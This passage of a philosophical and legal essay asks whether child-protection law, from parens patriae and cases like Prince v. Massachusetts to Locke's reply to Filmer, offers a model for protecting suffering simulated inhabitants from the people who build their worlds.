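# Child protection as a model for overseeing simulated inhabitants

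## The proposal and the questions it raises

A simulated world is a computer program that models a place and the beings who live in it. Suppose a man runs one on a computer in his spare room. It contains a village of four hundred people who can feel pain, and their minds run on the same computer as the rest of the village. He floods the village to see what they do. He makes some of them ill and keeps them ill for years of simulated time. When nothing is left, he restores the village from a saved copy and starts again. The computer has no network connection, he has told nobody about it, and a visitor in the hallway would hear only its fan.

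If the villagers were his children, a social worker could visit him and a court could remove them from his care. No official has such powers on behalf of the villagers. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that someone may need such powers, and uses child protection as the comparison.

The villagers are simulated inhabitants, beings whose minds and surroundings both run on a computer. The man is a world-builder, a person or organization that makes and controls a simulated world. A games company or a university department could also be one. The wider term "digital mind" covers any mind that runs on a computer, whether or not it is inside a simulated world. A chatbot, if it had a mind at all, would be a digital mind but not a simulated inhabitant.

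A moral patient is a being whose interests count for its own sake. People take care of a dog at least partly for the dog's sake, whereas they take care of a rare vase because they like looking at it or could sell it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) similarly distinguish machines that are "mere tools of humans" from minds whose interests could matter in their own right. They add that, on some accounts, a mind could matter in this way without being conscious. The argument about the village does not rely on that more contested claim, because its inhabitants suffer, and few people doubt that suffering matters to the one who has it.

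The assumption here that some simulated inhabitants can suffer is disputed. Bostrom and Shulman think it could come true, because in their view consciousness does not require biological neurons and a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also think it "not obvious" whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness in them unlikely, though they do not dismiss artificial consciousness outright. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance of an AI with any inner experience within ten years. The villagers of the man in the spare room can suffer by stipulation, so these disagreements do not affect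 the question of what anyone may do about him.

### What Bostrom and Shulman propose

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the first draft of their paper in 2020, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It is a long list of bullet points on subjects from the metaphysics of consciousness to the future of voting, and only one bullet makes the comparison with child abuse. Somebody could create digital minds inside a computer and imprison, torment or kill them, or copy them against their will, and the victims would be helpless and out of sight. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest that "some analog of the protective services that guard against human child abuse" may be necessary.

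That reasoning does not depend on the inhabitants being young. A simulated villager could be a fifty-year-old blacksmith with better judgment than the person running the simulation. But like a small child, he cannot get away or call for help, and whoever hurts him does it in private.

The bullet falls under a broader and more demanding one. Bostrom and Shulman write that society "needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware" that could house digital minds, and they include the monitoring of privately owned computers. The rule would therefore also cover a neighbour who owns the same model of machine and uses it to edit holiday films. To protect that neighbour's privacy, they imagine a digital inspector with full access to the machine, which would report whether a crime was under way and then discard its memories of the inspection. Besides cruelty, they want monitoring to guard against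 the theft of copied minds, which they compare to kidnapping, and AI systems that are dangerous to everybody else.

Bostrom and Shulman also propose that anyone who creates an AI with moral status has an obligation to consider its welfare, and that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. The second proposition covers the man who floods the village. They would let a contented digital actor play a character in agony, as human actors do, so long as the performance does not create a second mind inside the actor that really is in agony. The case of a historian who flooded the village once to learn how real towns might survive a flood would be harder to judge. Bostrom and Shulman allow that some limited harms to simulated characters might be justified where people could permissibly treat humans or animals in a similar way. They suspect that such exceptions will be rarer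 for digital minds, because it may be easier to reach the same goal without making anything suffer.

The proposed rules would also have to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough, because firms and states that produce minds for profit or power may lack a parent's ordinary sympathies. Child protection has little like this. Agencies step in after a child is born, and nobody needs a licence to become a parent.

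They put the propositions forward "very tentatively", say that they are not ready to endorse them "confidently", and ask for feedback. Some propositions are also worded more strongly than others. They say that society *needs* to be able to govern the hardware, but that a protective service *may* be needed. Rejecting the protective service as far-fetched therefore doesn't answer the claim about hardware, which is the one that would affect every home. The bullet on child abuse is very short and doesn't address how much evidence an official would need before entering a home, or where the rescued inhabitants would go.

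The child-protection model draws on existing family law. It gives someone who builds a simulated world limited authority over its inhabitants, like a parent's, which an outside body may override to prevent serious harm. Lawyers call this kind of authority fiduciary, meaning that the parent holds it for the child's benefit and loses it by abusing it. The state's power to override parents comes from an old doctrine, *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"), which lets it act as guardian of those who cannot protect themselves. Critics of child-protection agencies argue that the agencies often fail the children in their care.

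### Authority, permission and duty

The village raises three questions that people tend to argue about as one: whether the man has authority over the villagers because he made them, whether outsiders may override him, and whether they are obliged to.

Authority is the right to make decisions for another being and to exclude others from making them. Power is the ability to control what happens to that being, and a person can have one without the other. A kidnapper controls when a child eats and sleeps but has no right to. A mother away at sea can do nothing for her son that month, but she, not the neighbours, still has the right to choose his school. The man in the spare room has more power over the villagers than any parent has ever had over a child, but whether he has any authority over them is an open question that his power does not settle.

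Parental authority covers many decisions that outsiders dislike. A father may raise his daughter in a religion his neighbors think foolish, and officials have no right to stop him. If he refuses a blood transfusion she needs to live, a court may order the transfusion and then send her home with him. He keeps his authority over other decisions. Taking her out of his custody, called removal, is a much larger step. For each step, the law sets an intervention threshold, which specifies what kind of harm officials must show, and how strong their evidence must be, before they may act.

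Whether a person has authority over a child does not determine whether officials may overrule that person. Police may take a child from a kidnapper, who has no legal authority over the child. A grandmother who has raised a boy well for six years without applying for custody has no legal authority over him either, but it would be strange for an official to break up the household for that reason.

A further question is whether outsiders *must* act. Suppose a teacher reports that a girl comes to school bruised. The agency is allowed to visit the family but never does, and the father injures her badly. If the state owed her protection, it has wronged her, and she may have a claim against it. If the agency was free not to act, the father has wronged her but the state has not. The legal term for what the state would owe her is an affirmative duty to protect, which is an obligation to prevent harm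 by private persons in addition to the obligation not to do harm itself.

Nobody can have a duty to do what they aren't permitted to do, so outsiders are either forbidden to intervene, free to choose, or obliged to act. Each of these positions is compatible with the maker having authority or having none, which makes six combinations, and some of the less obvious ones are quite reasonable. For example, someone could deny that the man has any authority over the village but still want inspectors kept out, because they think searching everyone's computers would do more harm than the cruelty it uncovered. Someone else could grant him all the authority a father has and still hold that the state must stop the floods immediately.

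Keeping the questions separate exposes some bad arguments. "It's his computer" is a reason for outsiders to leave the man alone only if owning the machine gives him authority over the minds inside it and nobody may override that authority. Owning a house gives a man no authority over his lodger's children, and even a father's authority over his own children has limits. The opposite argument, that the man is cruel and so can never have had any authority, also fails, because courts take authority away from cruel parents, which they could not do if the parents had none to begin with.

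Bostrom and Shulman's propositions deal mostly with permission. The two write that society needs *to be able to* govern private hardware, but leave open how often it must do so. They assign makers a duty of consideration. They also observe that a parent has two reasons not to harm a child: the child's moral status and the special tie between them. Only the tie is specific to the parent. Moral status gives everyone a reason, so the case for letting outsiders protect the villagers does not depend on any theory of what makers owe to what they make.

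However, the comparison with child-abuse services also suggests that the man has something like a parent's authority over the inhabitants, which nobody has yet argued for. Those services deal with parents whom the law already treats as in charge. One could want inspectors for simulated worlds and still think that the man is nothing like a father. Another of Bostrom and Shulman's propositions even gives some support to that view, since it would forbid anyone to make an AI work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. Parents assign chores without asking, but under this proposition the man may not do the same to the blacksmith if the blacksmith can give or refuse consent.

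### The law in late 2026

No legal system yet protects a digital mind for its own sake, so whatever the man does to the villagers, he breaks no rule written to protect them. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that US law could recognise some future AI systems as persons and still require a switch for suspending them, but they treat such persons as hypothetical.

By June 2026, at least nine American state legislatures had moved in the opposite direction, introducing or enacting measures that deny AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to the Regulatory Review. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that excludes AI, software and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House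 passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but the state ended up with almost no AI legislation. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor hopes to revive some of his ideas. In September a Kentucky representative proposed a similar law that would also stop defendants from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

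Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), in force since May 1, 2024, bars governmental entities from granting or recognising the legal personhood of artificial intelligence, bodies of water, plants, weather, astronomical objects and nonhuman animals, among others. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) helps explain this range by describing the Idaho and Utah statutes as reactions to campaigns for the personhood of animals, nature and sentient machines. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which once went to court on behalf of an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, has sued to overturn Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026.

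Utah denies legal personhood to both AI and dogs, but it also punishes people who torture dogs. A state can therefore protect a being from cruelty without making it a legal person, and Utah's ban on AI personhood would not by itself prevent a cruelty law for simulated inhabitants.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include the villagers, and its definition of an "owner" includes anyone who creates or controls such a system, so the man would be one. Owners would have to oversee AI whose outputs could affect "human welfare, property, or public safety", but a sealed village affects none of these. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never develop inner experience, the bill's sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, answered "imago dei", the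 doctrine that humans bear God's image.

The bill has not passed. The House Technology and Innovation Committee heard testimony on it in October and November 2025, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page shows no committee report and no vote by the full House. Ford (2026), in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*, counted eight AI bills pending there in November and thought major regulation unlikely before the end of the year, as did Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. If the bill became law, Ohio legislators who later wanted to punish cruelty to simulated inhabitants would have to amend it or draft the new law to avoid conflicting with it, because a cruelty law presupposes a victim who can feel.

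## The case for treating a world-builder like a parent

A legislature that wanted to protect the villagers could borrow from several bodies of law. Under property law alone, the man could do what he liked with his machine. Under something like an animal-cruelty statute, officials could punish him for torture or starvation, but he could otherwise run the village for his own purposes, as a farmer runs a herd. Family law is stricter, because parents are expected to act for their child's benefit.

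The best argument for the child-protection model is that judges have spent centuries on a very similar problem. They have had to deal with helpless children in private homes, adults who usually do well enough, and officials who can do damage too. They have also made some bad mistakes, which are worth studying to avoid repeating them with simulated inhabitants.

### The state as guardian

*Parens patriae* began as a power of the English crown. Ferrer recounts in *Razing & Rebuilding Delinquency Courts* that by 1324 English law recognised that the king could act for people who could not legally act for themselves. In the sixteenth century the Court of Wards and Liveries exercised this power over children who had inherited land. The crown collected the income from the land and owed the child very little in return. After that court was abolished in 1660, the Court of Chancery took over guardianship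 of children, which Ferrer suspects was partly a historical accident.

For a time Chancery's protection mattered mainly to children with property, since the state had no means of looking after all the others. By the 1840s Lord Chancellor Cottenham was insisting that property made no difference, and that the court protected infants (in law, anyone under age) simply because they were infants. In an 1848 case, Chancery took children who owned nothing away from their father because staying with him was bad for them. Wang observes in *The Continuing Turbulence Surrounding the Parens Patriae Concept in American Juvenile Courts* that in most of the early English cases the court was protecting children from their own parents. The child-protection model needs this part of the doctrine, which is also the part with the longest history.

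American judges used the doctrine differently, to justify confining children. A Pennsylvania woman complained to a justice of the peace that her daughter, Mary Ann Crouse, was beyond her control because of "vicious conduct". A magistrate sent the girl to the Philadelphia House of Refuge, which took in young lawbreakers along with children who had committed no crime. Mary Ann's father petitioned for her release, arguing that the state could not confine her without a jury trial. In *Ex parte Crouse* (1839), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused. The judges reasoned that the House of Refuge was a school and not a prison, and that the public may take over a child's education when the parents are "incompetent or corrupt". They did not find that Mary Ann's father was either. Nothing in the opinion suggests that he or his daughter had a chance to answer the evidence. Ferrer cites a history of the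 House of Refuge that describes floggings and solitary confinement in dark cells.

Other courts followed. Wang describes an Ohio case in which officials took a widower's three children, all under six, from his home without notice. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1881. In 1905 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court argued that a father needs no legal process to keep his son indoors, so the state needs none when it takes the father's place. The trouble with this argument is that a father knows his son. Officials who take a stranger's child need a hearing first, to find out whether what they have heard about the family is true.

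The US Supreme Court limited the power of juvenile courts in *In re Gault* (1967). An Arizona judge had committed fifteen-year-old Gerald Gault to a state industrial school for making a lewd telephone call, possibly until he turned twenty-one. An adult would have faced a small fine or at most two months in jail. The neighbour who had complained never appeared in court. Justice Abe Fortas wrote that the phrase *parens patriae* had helped people rationalise denying children the Constitution's protections, although "its meaning is murky and its historic credentials are of dubious relevance". The Court required that children who could be committed to an institution receive notice of the charges, a lawyer, the chance to question witnesses and the right to stay silent.

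Ferrer goes further than Fortas and wants delinquency courts to abandon the doctrine altogether, because in his view it has always put control of children ahead of care for them. But he is criticising courts that deal with children's own misbehaviour. The villagers have done nothing wrong, so their case is closer to the old Chancery practice of protecting children from bad guardians. This distinction only partly answers his objection, because the Ohio widower's case was also a protective one, and his children still lost their home without anyone hearing him. Anyone who borrows *parens patriae* for simulated worlds should therefore also adopt the procedures of *Gault*.

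### What parents may decide without asking

The law of parental rights grew out of a fear that the state would take over the raising of children. In 1919 Nebraska banned the teaching of modern foreign languages in the primary grades, even in private schools, and prosecuted a teacher, Robert Meyer, for teaching a boy to read German. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction in *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923). Justice James McReynolds compared the law to ancient Sparta, which moved boys into barracks at seven. Two years later, McReynolds wrote in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* that "the child is not the mere creature of the state," and the Court struck down an Oregon law that would have forced nearly all children into public schools.

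*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) extended the protection to Amish parents who kept their children out of school after the eighth grade, but the Court added that a state may limit parents whose decisions endanger a child's health or safety. *Troxel v. Granville* (2000) concerned a Washington statute that let anyone ask a court for time with a child. Two grandparents wanted to see their late son's daughters more often than the girls' mother offered, and the Court sided with the mother. Four justices said that courts must presume that a fit parent acts in her child's interests, so a judge may not overrule her merely because he would have decided differently.

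Recent decisions have strengthened this protection. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for religious parents in Maryland whose school board had stopped letting them withdraw their children from lessons with LGBTQ-themed storybooks. The majority applied strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show that its policy serves an interest of the highest order and is narrowly tailored to it. Ordinarily, a law that applies to everyone doesn't have to pass that test, even if it burdens religion. The Court had explained *Yoder* as an exception because that case involved both the free exercise of religion and a parent's right to direct a child's education, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Free Exercise of Religion at School*.

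In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court considered California policies that barred schools from telling parents about a child's gender transition without the child's consent. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), the Court held that objecting parents, religious or not, were likely to win, and it reinstated an order blocking the policies while the case continued. Justice Amy Coney Barrett stressed that this assessment was preliminary. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the Court had moved far too fast, but she too had "no doubt that parents have rights". The majority noted that California could still enforce its child-abuse laws and remove children from unfit parents.

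The Court is also scheduled to hear *International Partners for Ethical Care v. Ferguson* on December 7, 2026, according to First Liberty Institute's *Parents Urge U.S. Supreme Court to Allow Suit Challenging Washington State Law*. The case concerns a 2023 Washington law that lets shelters for runaways contact a state agency instead of the parents when a child is seeking gender-affirming or reproductive care. Gooding (2026) explains in *Transgender rights return to the Supreme Court through unexpected question* that the justices will decide only when parents may sue over such a policy, so the case is unlikely to settle how far parents' authority extends.

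Some judges and scholars disagree about how old these rights are. Barrett treats them as deeply rooted, but Jeffrey Shulman (a legal scholar, not the Carl Shulman of the digital-minds propositions) finds the roots shallow in *Meyer, Pierce, and the History of the Entire Human Race*. He shows that nineteenth-century American courts regarded a father's absolute power over his children as barbarous, and held that parents were entrusted with custody only as long as they took proper care of the child. Cai, Ziegler and colleagues, in *Brief of Legal History and Family Law Scholars as Amici Curiae*, call parental rights "fundamental but far from absolute", though one would expect them to stress the limits, since they filed the brief in support of Washington. Nobody in this dispute thinks that a parent may torture a child. The dispute is about schoolbooks, names and medical decisions, and the child-protection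 model would leave the equivalent decisions to the world-builder anyway.

The man in the spare room has none of these rights, since no court regards the villagers as his children. But he might reasonably ask for the same benefit of the doubt as a parent.

### Sarah Prince and Betty Simmons

On the evening of December 18, 1941, Sarah Prince was getting ready to preach on the streets of Brockton, Massachusetts. She was a Jehovah's Witness with two young sons and legal custody of her nine-year-old niece, Betty Simmons. The children asked to come. She refused, they cried, and she gave in. Betty stood near an intersection, about twenty feet from her aunt, and held up copies of *Watchtower* and *Consolation*, but nobody took one. The bag on her shoulder advertised them at five cents each.

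Shortly before 8:45, a school attendance officer named Perkins, who had already warned Prince, came up and asked for the girl's name. Prince wouldn't give it, but told him which school Betty went to. He gave them five minutes to get off the street. Prince answered that nobody could stop the child from exercising her God-given right to preach, then took her home to bed.

Massachusetts barred boys under twelve and girls under eighteen from selling magazines or any other goods in public places. Prince faced three charges: refusing to tell an officer Betty's identity and age, supplying her with magazines to sell, and letting her work illegally. The trial court convicted Prince on all three and imposed moderate fines. The state's highest court overturned the first conviction and upheld the other two.

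Prince appealed to the US Supreme Court, citing her own and Betty's religious freedom and a parent's right to bring up a child. She argued that the state had to show a clear and present danger to Betty, and that a girl standing near her guardian on a street where other children were out shopping was in no danger.

Rutledge's opinion in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) upheld the convictions. He accepted that the care of a child belongs first to the parents, that there is a "private realm of family life which the state cannot enter", and that a law barring everyone, adults included, from selling literature in the street would be unconstitutional. But the state as *parens patriae* could already make children go to school, restrict their work and have them vaccinated, whatever their parents believed. Rutledge argued that it had more authority over children than over adults because a democracy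 depends on young people growing into healthy and capable citizens. He added that preaching in the street can lead to situations that even adults find hard to handle, and that a guardian's presence makes them less likely without ruling them out. "Parents may be free to become martyrs themselves," he wrote, but they may not make martyrs of children who are too young to choose. He confined the ruling to the facts of the case.

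Only five of the nine justices accepted this reasoning. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting from Rutledge's opinion, would have required the state to prove "grave, immediate, substantial" harm. He found no evidence of any harm. Betty had gone out willingly, with an adult nearby, and he thought that children busy with religious work were if anything less exposed to the vices of the street. He also considered that the defendant was a Jehovah's Witness. Mobs had beaten Witnesses and officials had revived forgotten laws to harass them, and Murphy did not want to give those officials another law to use.

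Justice Robert Jackson, joined by Justices Owen Roberts and Felix Frankfurter, agreed that the convictions should stand but disagreed with Rutledge about where the limits on religious freedom should lie. Jackson thought religious activity should be almost entirely free while it concerns only members of the faith, and that its limits begin where it affects the liberties of other people or the public. In his view, raising money from strangers on the street affected the public, whatever the preacher's age.

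In one respect, *Prince* supports intervention against cruelty quite strongly. If a state needs no proof of injury to stop an aunt from letting a willing girl hold up magazines beside her, it can surely stop the aunt from drowning the girl. The floods would also pass Murphy's much harder test, if the villagers count as beings the state may protect.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption, though. Under Jackson's test, the man may do as he likes until his conduct affects "others", and the dispute is over whether the villagers legally count as others. Rutledge's argument has a similar gap. He justified the state's wider authority over children by their future as citizens, but the blacksmith is fifty and will never be a citizen. A court that wanted to protect him would have to rely on his suffering alone. That seems to me a better reason than citizenship, but Rutledge did not give it.

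In *Prince*, Betty was on a public street in front of a school officer, and much of Rutledge's argument concerned the dangers of streets. He did not say when officials may enter a home, let alone search a computer in one. The penalty was a fine, and Betty stayed with her aunt throughout. The case is therefore rather poor authority for the inspections needed to enforce a rule against cruelty, though it supports the rule itself well.

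The majority opinion should also not be relied on too heavily, because a power broad enough to stop a girl from distributing magazines would also cover many harmless simulated worlds, especially ones built by people whose beliefs their neighbours dislike. Someone drafting a law for the village would do better to base the state's power on Rutledge's majority opinion and the threshold for using it on Murphy's dissent.

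### The model as a list of claims

Put together from these sources, the child-protection model makes five claims:

1. A world-builder may run the world as he sees fit unless somebody shows good reason to override him.
2. Only serious harm to the inhabitants is a good enough reason.
3. Someone independent of the world-builder decides whether the harm is serious enough.
4. That body acts only on evidence about the particular world in question.
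5. It uses the mildest measure that will stop the harm.

The presumption in the maker's favour comes from *Pierce* and *Troxel*, but *Troxel* protects only fit parents and relies on the expectation that most parents love their children. A games company may not love its villagers, so a world-builder's presumption would need another basis. One possible basis is that outsiders may not know what is good for the inhabitants. Bostrom and Shulman point out that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human. Inhabitants who live in permanent darkness may be perfectly contented, and their maker is likely to know this even when an inspector doesn't. This is a reason to defer to a maker who has studied how his inhabitants fare, but not to one who has never looked, so a legislature could sensibly reserve the presumption for makers who keep some record of how their inhabitants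 fare.

Family law supplies a familiar list of injuries and forms of neglect for setting the floor of harm, but it has no way of measuring them in a world that its owner can speed up, rewind and copy. A villager who is ill for two years of simulated time may have been ill for one afternoon of the owner's time. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time depends on the speed of the computation, and that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. On their view, the law would have to measure harm in simulated time. They also hold that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, other things being equal. If the owner floods the village, restores it from a saved copy and floods it again, he would then have done the harm twice, even if no villager remembers the first flood. Someone who thinks that an exact repetition adds nothing would disagree,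 and legislators would have to choose between the two views. They would also have to decide whether deleting a village counts as killing the people in it, a question that no list of injuries to children has had to address.

An outside body is the easiest part of child protection to borrow, because courts already exist and *Gault* sets out procedures for them to follow. The man would get notice, a lawyer and a chance to answer. The villagers would need a representative too, though they may be better off than Mary Ann Crouse was, because the blacksmith could describe the floods himself if somebody gave him a way to communicate. The model would still need a way to inspect the machine that the owner can trust. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the source code of their digital inspector might be public, so that everyone concerned could check how it works. They admit that cryptography might also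 make some things easier to hide.

Child protection differs most sharply from what Bostrom and Shulman propose in its demand for evidence. A child-abuse investigation normally begins with a report about a particular family. Officials do not search every home once a month, although they would surely find more cruelty if they did. Monitoring all hardware that could house digital minds is much closer to the monthly search. But reports about children come from teachers, doctors and neighbours who see them, and nobody but the man sees the villagers. If a legislature copied the evidence rule unchanged, he could go on flooding the village for the rest of his life. The model therefore needs a new source of reports or a lower standard of evidence for inspecting a simulation.

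Family law does at least offer useful guidance on remedies. In *Mahmoud*, the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the school board to warn parents about the storybooks and let them take their children out of the lessons, without banning the books. Under federal child-welfare law, agencies are generally expected to make reasonable efforts to keep a family together before removing a child. For the village, a court could begin by ordering the man to stop the floods, or by taking away only his control of the weather.

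Removal is one of the harshest steps in family law because a child loses her home, her school and her friends all at once. For the simulated villagers, it might be one of the gentler remedies. A court could move the whole village to another computer, and the villagers might wake up next to the same neighbours without noticing anything. Bostrom and Shulman think that such a transfer can preserve what matters in survival, and that it need not be objectionable if the minds consent. Removal would still be severe for the man, and the court would have to find somebody willing to run a village of four hundred people indefinitely.

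### Why a pluralist might accept the floor

Pluralists will object to all of this on principle. Pluralists here are people who think that there are many good ways to live, that nobody is entitled to rank them for everyone else, and that people should be free to build worlds that others find ugly or pointless. An agency with access to private worlds will look to them like McReynolds's Sparta.

But the pluralist's reason for leaving the man alone also applies to the people he floods. If it matters that each person can live as he sees fit, it matters for the blacksmith too, who presumably wants to keep working. If the man were the only person in his world, he could make it as harsh as he liked. Rutledge drew the same distinction in his remark about martyrs, and one can accept it without accepting how he applied it in Betty's case.

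A minimum standard also leaves room for variety. It rules out a few things without ranking the worlds that remain. A monastery, a permanent carnival and a village without electricity could all meet it. A rule requiring every world to be as happy as possible would allow less variety, because officials would have to decide what happiness is and impose their answer.

The pluralist may also have a selfish reason. Bostrom and Shulman believe that a sufficiently good emulation of a human brain could count as that person's survival. If they are right, some people who now want a world of their own may end up living in one, on hardware somebody else owns. They would want guaranteed protection from its owner, and they would find it hard to ask for that while refusing it to the villagers.

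A pluralist should worry most that the floor of forbidden harms will rise. The judges in *Crouse* appealed to the public's interest in the "virtue" of its members, an interest with no obvious limit. By 1914, in a case Wang describes, the Washington Supreme Court was dealing with a girl whose delinquent act was singing for wages in a restaurant that served wine and beer. Officials with access to simulated worlds could drift the same way, from stopping torture to correcting bad taste. A pluralist could reasonably accept the floor if the list is short and the legislature writes it down before anyone inspects a simulation.

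## The view that making a being gives authority over it

The man in the spare room may think he doesn't need family law to justify his authority over the villagers, because he made them. The blacksmith did not exist before the man started, and everything the blacksmith has, including his trade and his neighbours, came from the man's work. The man took nothing from anybody in making the villagers. He might add that a blacksmith who had the choice would prefer a life with floods to no life at all.

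If making a being gives authority over it, the man has much more than a parent's limited authority, and a legislature that forbids the floods is interfering in his private business. Few people now defend this view of human parents, but it was respectable in the seventeenth century. Its most famous critic relied partly on the fact that parents do not know how a child works. A world-builder may know exactly how the blacksmith works, so he has some reason to think that this refutation does not apply to him.

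### Begetting, conquest and the power of fathers

In *On the original acquisition of rights over persons*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on war and peace, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius traced rights over other people to generation (the begetting of a child), consent and crime. Franklin-Hall (2012), in *Creation and Authority*, points out that parental rights are the only acquired rights in Grotius's system that do not begin with an act of will by the person they restrict. A baby has done nothing to lose any liberty, unlike someone who consents or commits a crime.

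Grotius also gave a different reason for parental authority: someone who cannot rule himself should have another person rule him. This explains why a small child must obey somebody, but not why it should be the child's parents. Franklin-Hall suggests that Grotius may have needed generation only to explain why the parents, rather than other adults, should take charge. On that reading, having made the villagers would give the man first claim to whatever authority their needs call for, which would be very little in the case of a competent blacksmith of fifty.

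Samuel von Pufendorf, a German jurist writing in 1672, reported that Grotius and most other writers based parental power on procreation because parents "in some measure, resemble the divine Creator" when they bring a person into existence. Grotius does not appear to have made this comparison. Franklin-Hall thinks Pufendorf may have supplied it because he could not otherwise see how a merely bodily act could give anyone a right. Pufendorf preferred to base the power on the child's need for care. He added that no reasonable adult would object to having been under limited parental authority as a child, so one may treat the child as having agreed to it. A world-builder could defend many of his decisions this way, but not the floods, since no reasonable inhabitant would approve of them in retrospect.

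Sir Robert Filmer, an English royalist, used fathers' authority over the children they beget to defend the authority of kings. Some of his opponents held that people are born free and set up governments by agreement. In *Patriarcha, or the Natural Power of Kings* (1680), Filmer replied that everybody is born subject to a father, that Adam had this power over all his descendants, and that kings now hold it as his heirs. To prove that the power included life and death, he cited, among other evidence, the biblical story of Judah, who ordered his daughter-in-law burned for harlotry. Filmer wrote that a father "governs by no other law than by his own will" and that no nation gives children a legal remedy against him. He thought the law of nature obliges a father to do his best to preserve his family, but the children could not enforce this duty.

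Filmer's theory of fatherhood strongly favours the man in the spare room. But Filmer also placed every father under the king, and wrote that a father's power "gives place and is subordinate to the power of the magistrate". The villagers would have no right to complain about the floods, but the king could still order the man to stop them. So even this extreme defence of a father's power does not protect a world-builder from inspectors sent by the sovereign.

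Thomas Hobbes wanted rulers to have absolute power too, but he thought begetting a child was a poor basis for it. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he objected that every child has two parents. If begetting gave dominion, both would have it equally, and nobody can obey two masters. He derived dominion from the child's consent instead, which he thought could be presumed. People submit to rulers to stay alive, he reasoned, so we may suppose that everyone has promised obedience to whoever can save or destroy them. An infant is first in the power of its mother, who can feed it or abandon it. If she feeds it, it owes her its life and must obey her, but if she abandons it and a stranger takes it in, it must obey the stranger.

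A man who can delete a simulated village and restore it from a copy has the power to save or destroy its inhabitants that Hobbes describes. If he works alone, he also avoids the problem of two masters, which a games company with sixty programmers would face. But his authority would still depend on the villagers' promise to obey him. Hobbes denied that conquest alone creates any obligation. A beaten enemy becomes a subject only when he submits, by words or some other sign, and the victor trusts him with physical freedom. Captives in chains owe nothing, and may "justly" kill their master and escape. The villagers have never heard of the man, so they have given him no sign of submission.

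The man running the simulation could announce himself from the sky and offer the villagers dry weather in return for obedience. Hobbes would probably accept their promise to obey as valid, because he thought that promises made from fear can bind. Most people today would call it extortion, since the man controls the danger he is offering to remove. Like Filmer, Hobbes leaves the state free to step in. He held that a country's sovereign has dominion over everyone who resides there, and if the villagers reside anywhere, they reside in the country where the computer is.

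### Locke's reply to Filmer

John Locke noticed that Filmer never explains why begetting a child should give a father power over it. In the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), Locke therefore supplies a reason he had heard from others, that fathers give their children "life and being", and answers it in sections 52 to 54.

He first argues that fathers would not have this power even if they did give life, because a person who gives something does not always have a right to take it back. Franklin-Hall allows the opposing argument a little force where a person could not have existed without the limit on his life. A child with an inherited disease that will kill him at thirty is one example, and perhaps he cannot complain to his parents that his life is short. Killing a healthy man of thirty is very different, even if the killer is his father. Simulated worlds could contain both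 cases. A world-builder who makes a people with a natural lifespan of ten years can perhaps say that those particular people could not have had any other lives. He can't say this of the blacksmith, who would have gone on living if nobody had flooded the village.

Locke then denies that fathers give life at all. He argues that God gives it, and that a man cannot give life without understanding it. Anatomists who had spent their careers dissecting bodies admitted they did not know what many parts were for, and Locke finds it ridiculous to credit an ignorant ploughman with building such an "admirable engine".

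In section 53 Locke describes what giving life would involve. The maker would have to shape the parts of a living creature, suit them to their uses, fit them together and put a living soul into the result. Locke concedes that anyone who could do that "might indeed have some pretence to destroy his own workmanship" ("pretence" here means a claim). He then sets a test for any father who thinks he has this skill. The father must count the parts of his child's body, explain what each one does, say when sensation began and how the child thinks, and mend the child when it is out of order.

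In section 54, Locke adds that a true maker must intend what he makes. He argues that a child is too intricate for anyone to build without designing it, and doubts that one father in a thousand thinks of anything except his appetite when he conceives a child. Even couples who want a child are, in his view, only the "occasions" of its existence. He compares them to Deucalion and his wife, who in Greek myth made a new human race by throwing pebbles over their heads.

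Locke also argued that even if parents did make their children and gained absolute power by doing so, the mother would have at least an equal share, since she nourishes the child in her body for months. That would rule out Filmer's solitary monarch. The same argument would also be a problem for most world-builders, because large simulations usually have many authors. If each of sixty programmers had absolute power over the blacksmith, they could give conflicting orders about whether to drown him.

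### Nozick's dilemma and Okin's use of it

Locke's own theory of property seems to undermine this. He held that people come to own unowned things by working on them, and parents work on their children. Robert Nozick remarked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that ownership of what one has made "would seem to follow from Locke's theory", and that Locke had to answer Filmer in detail to show that it doesn't.

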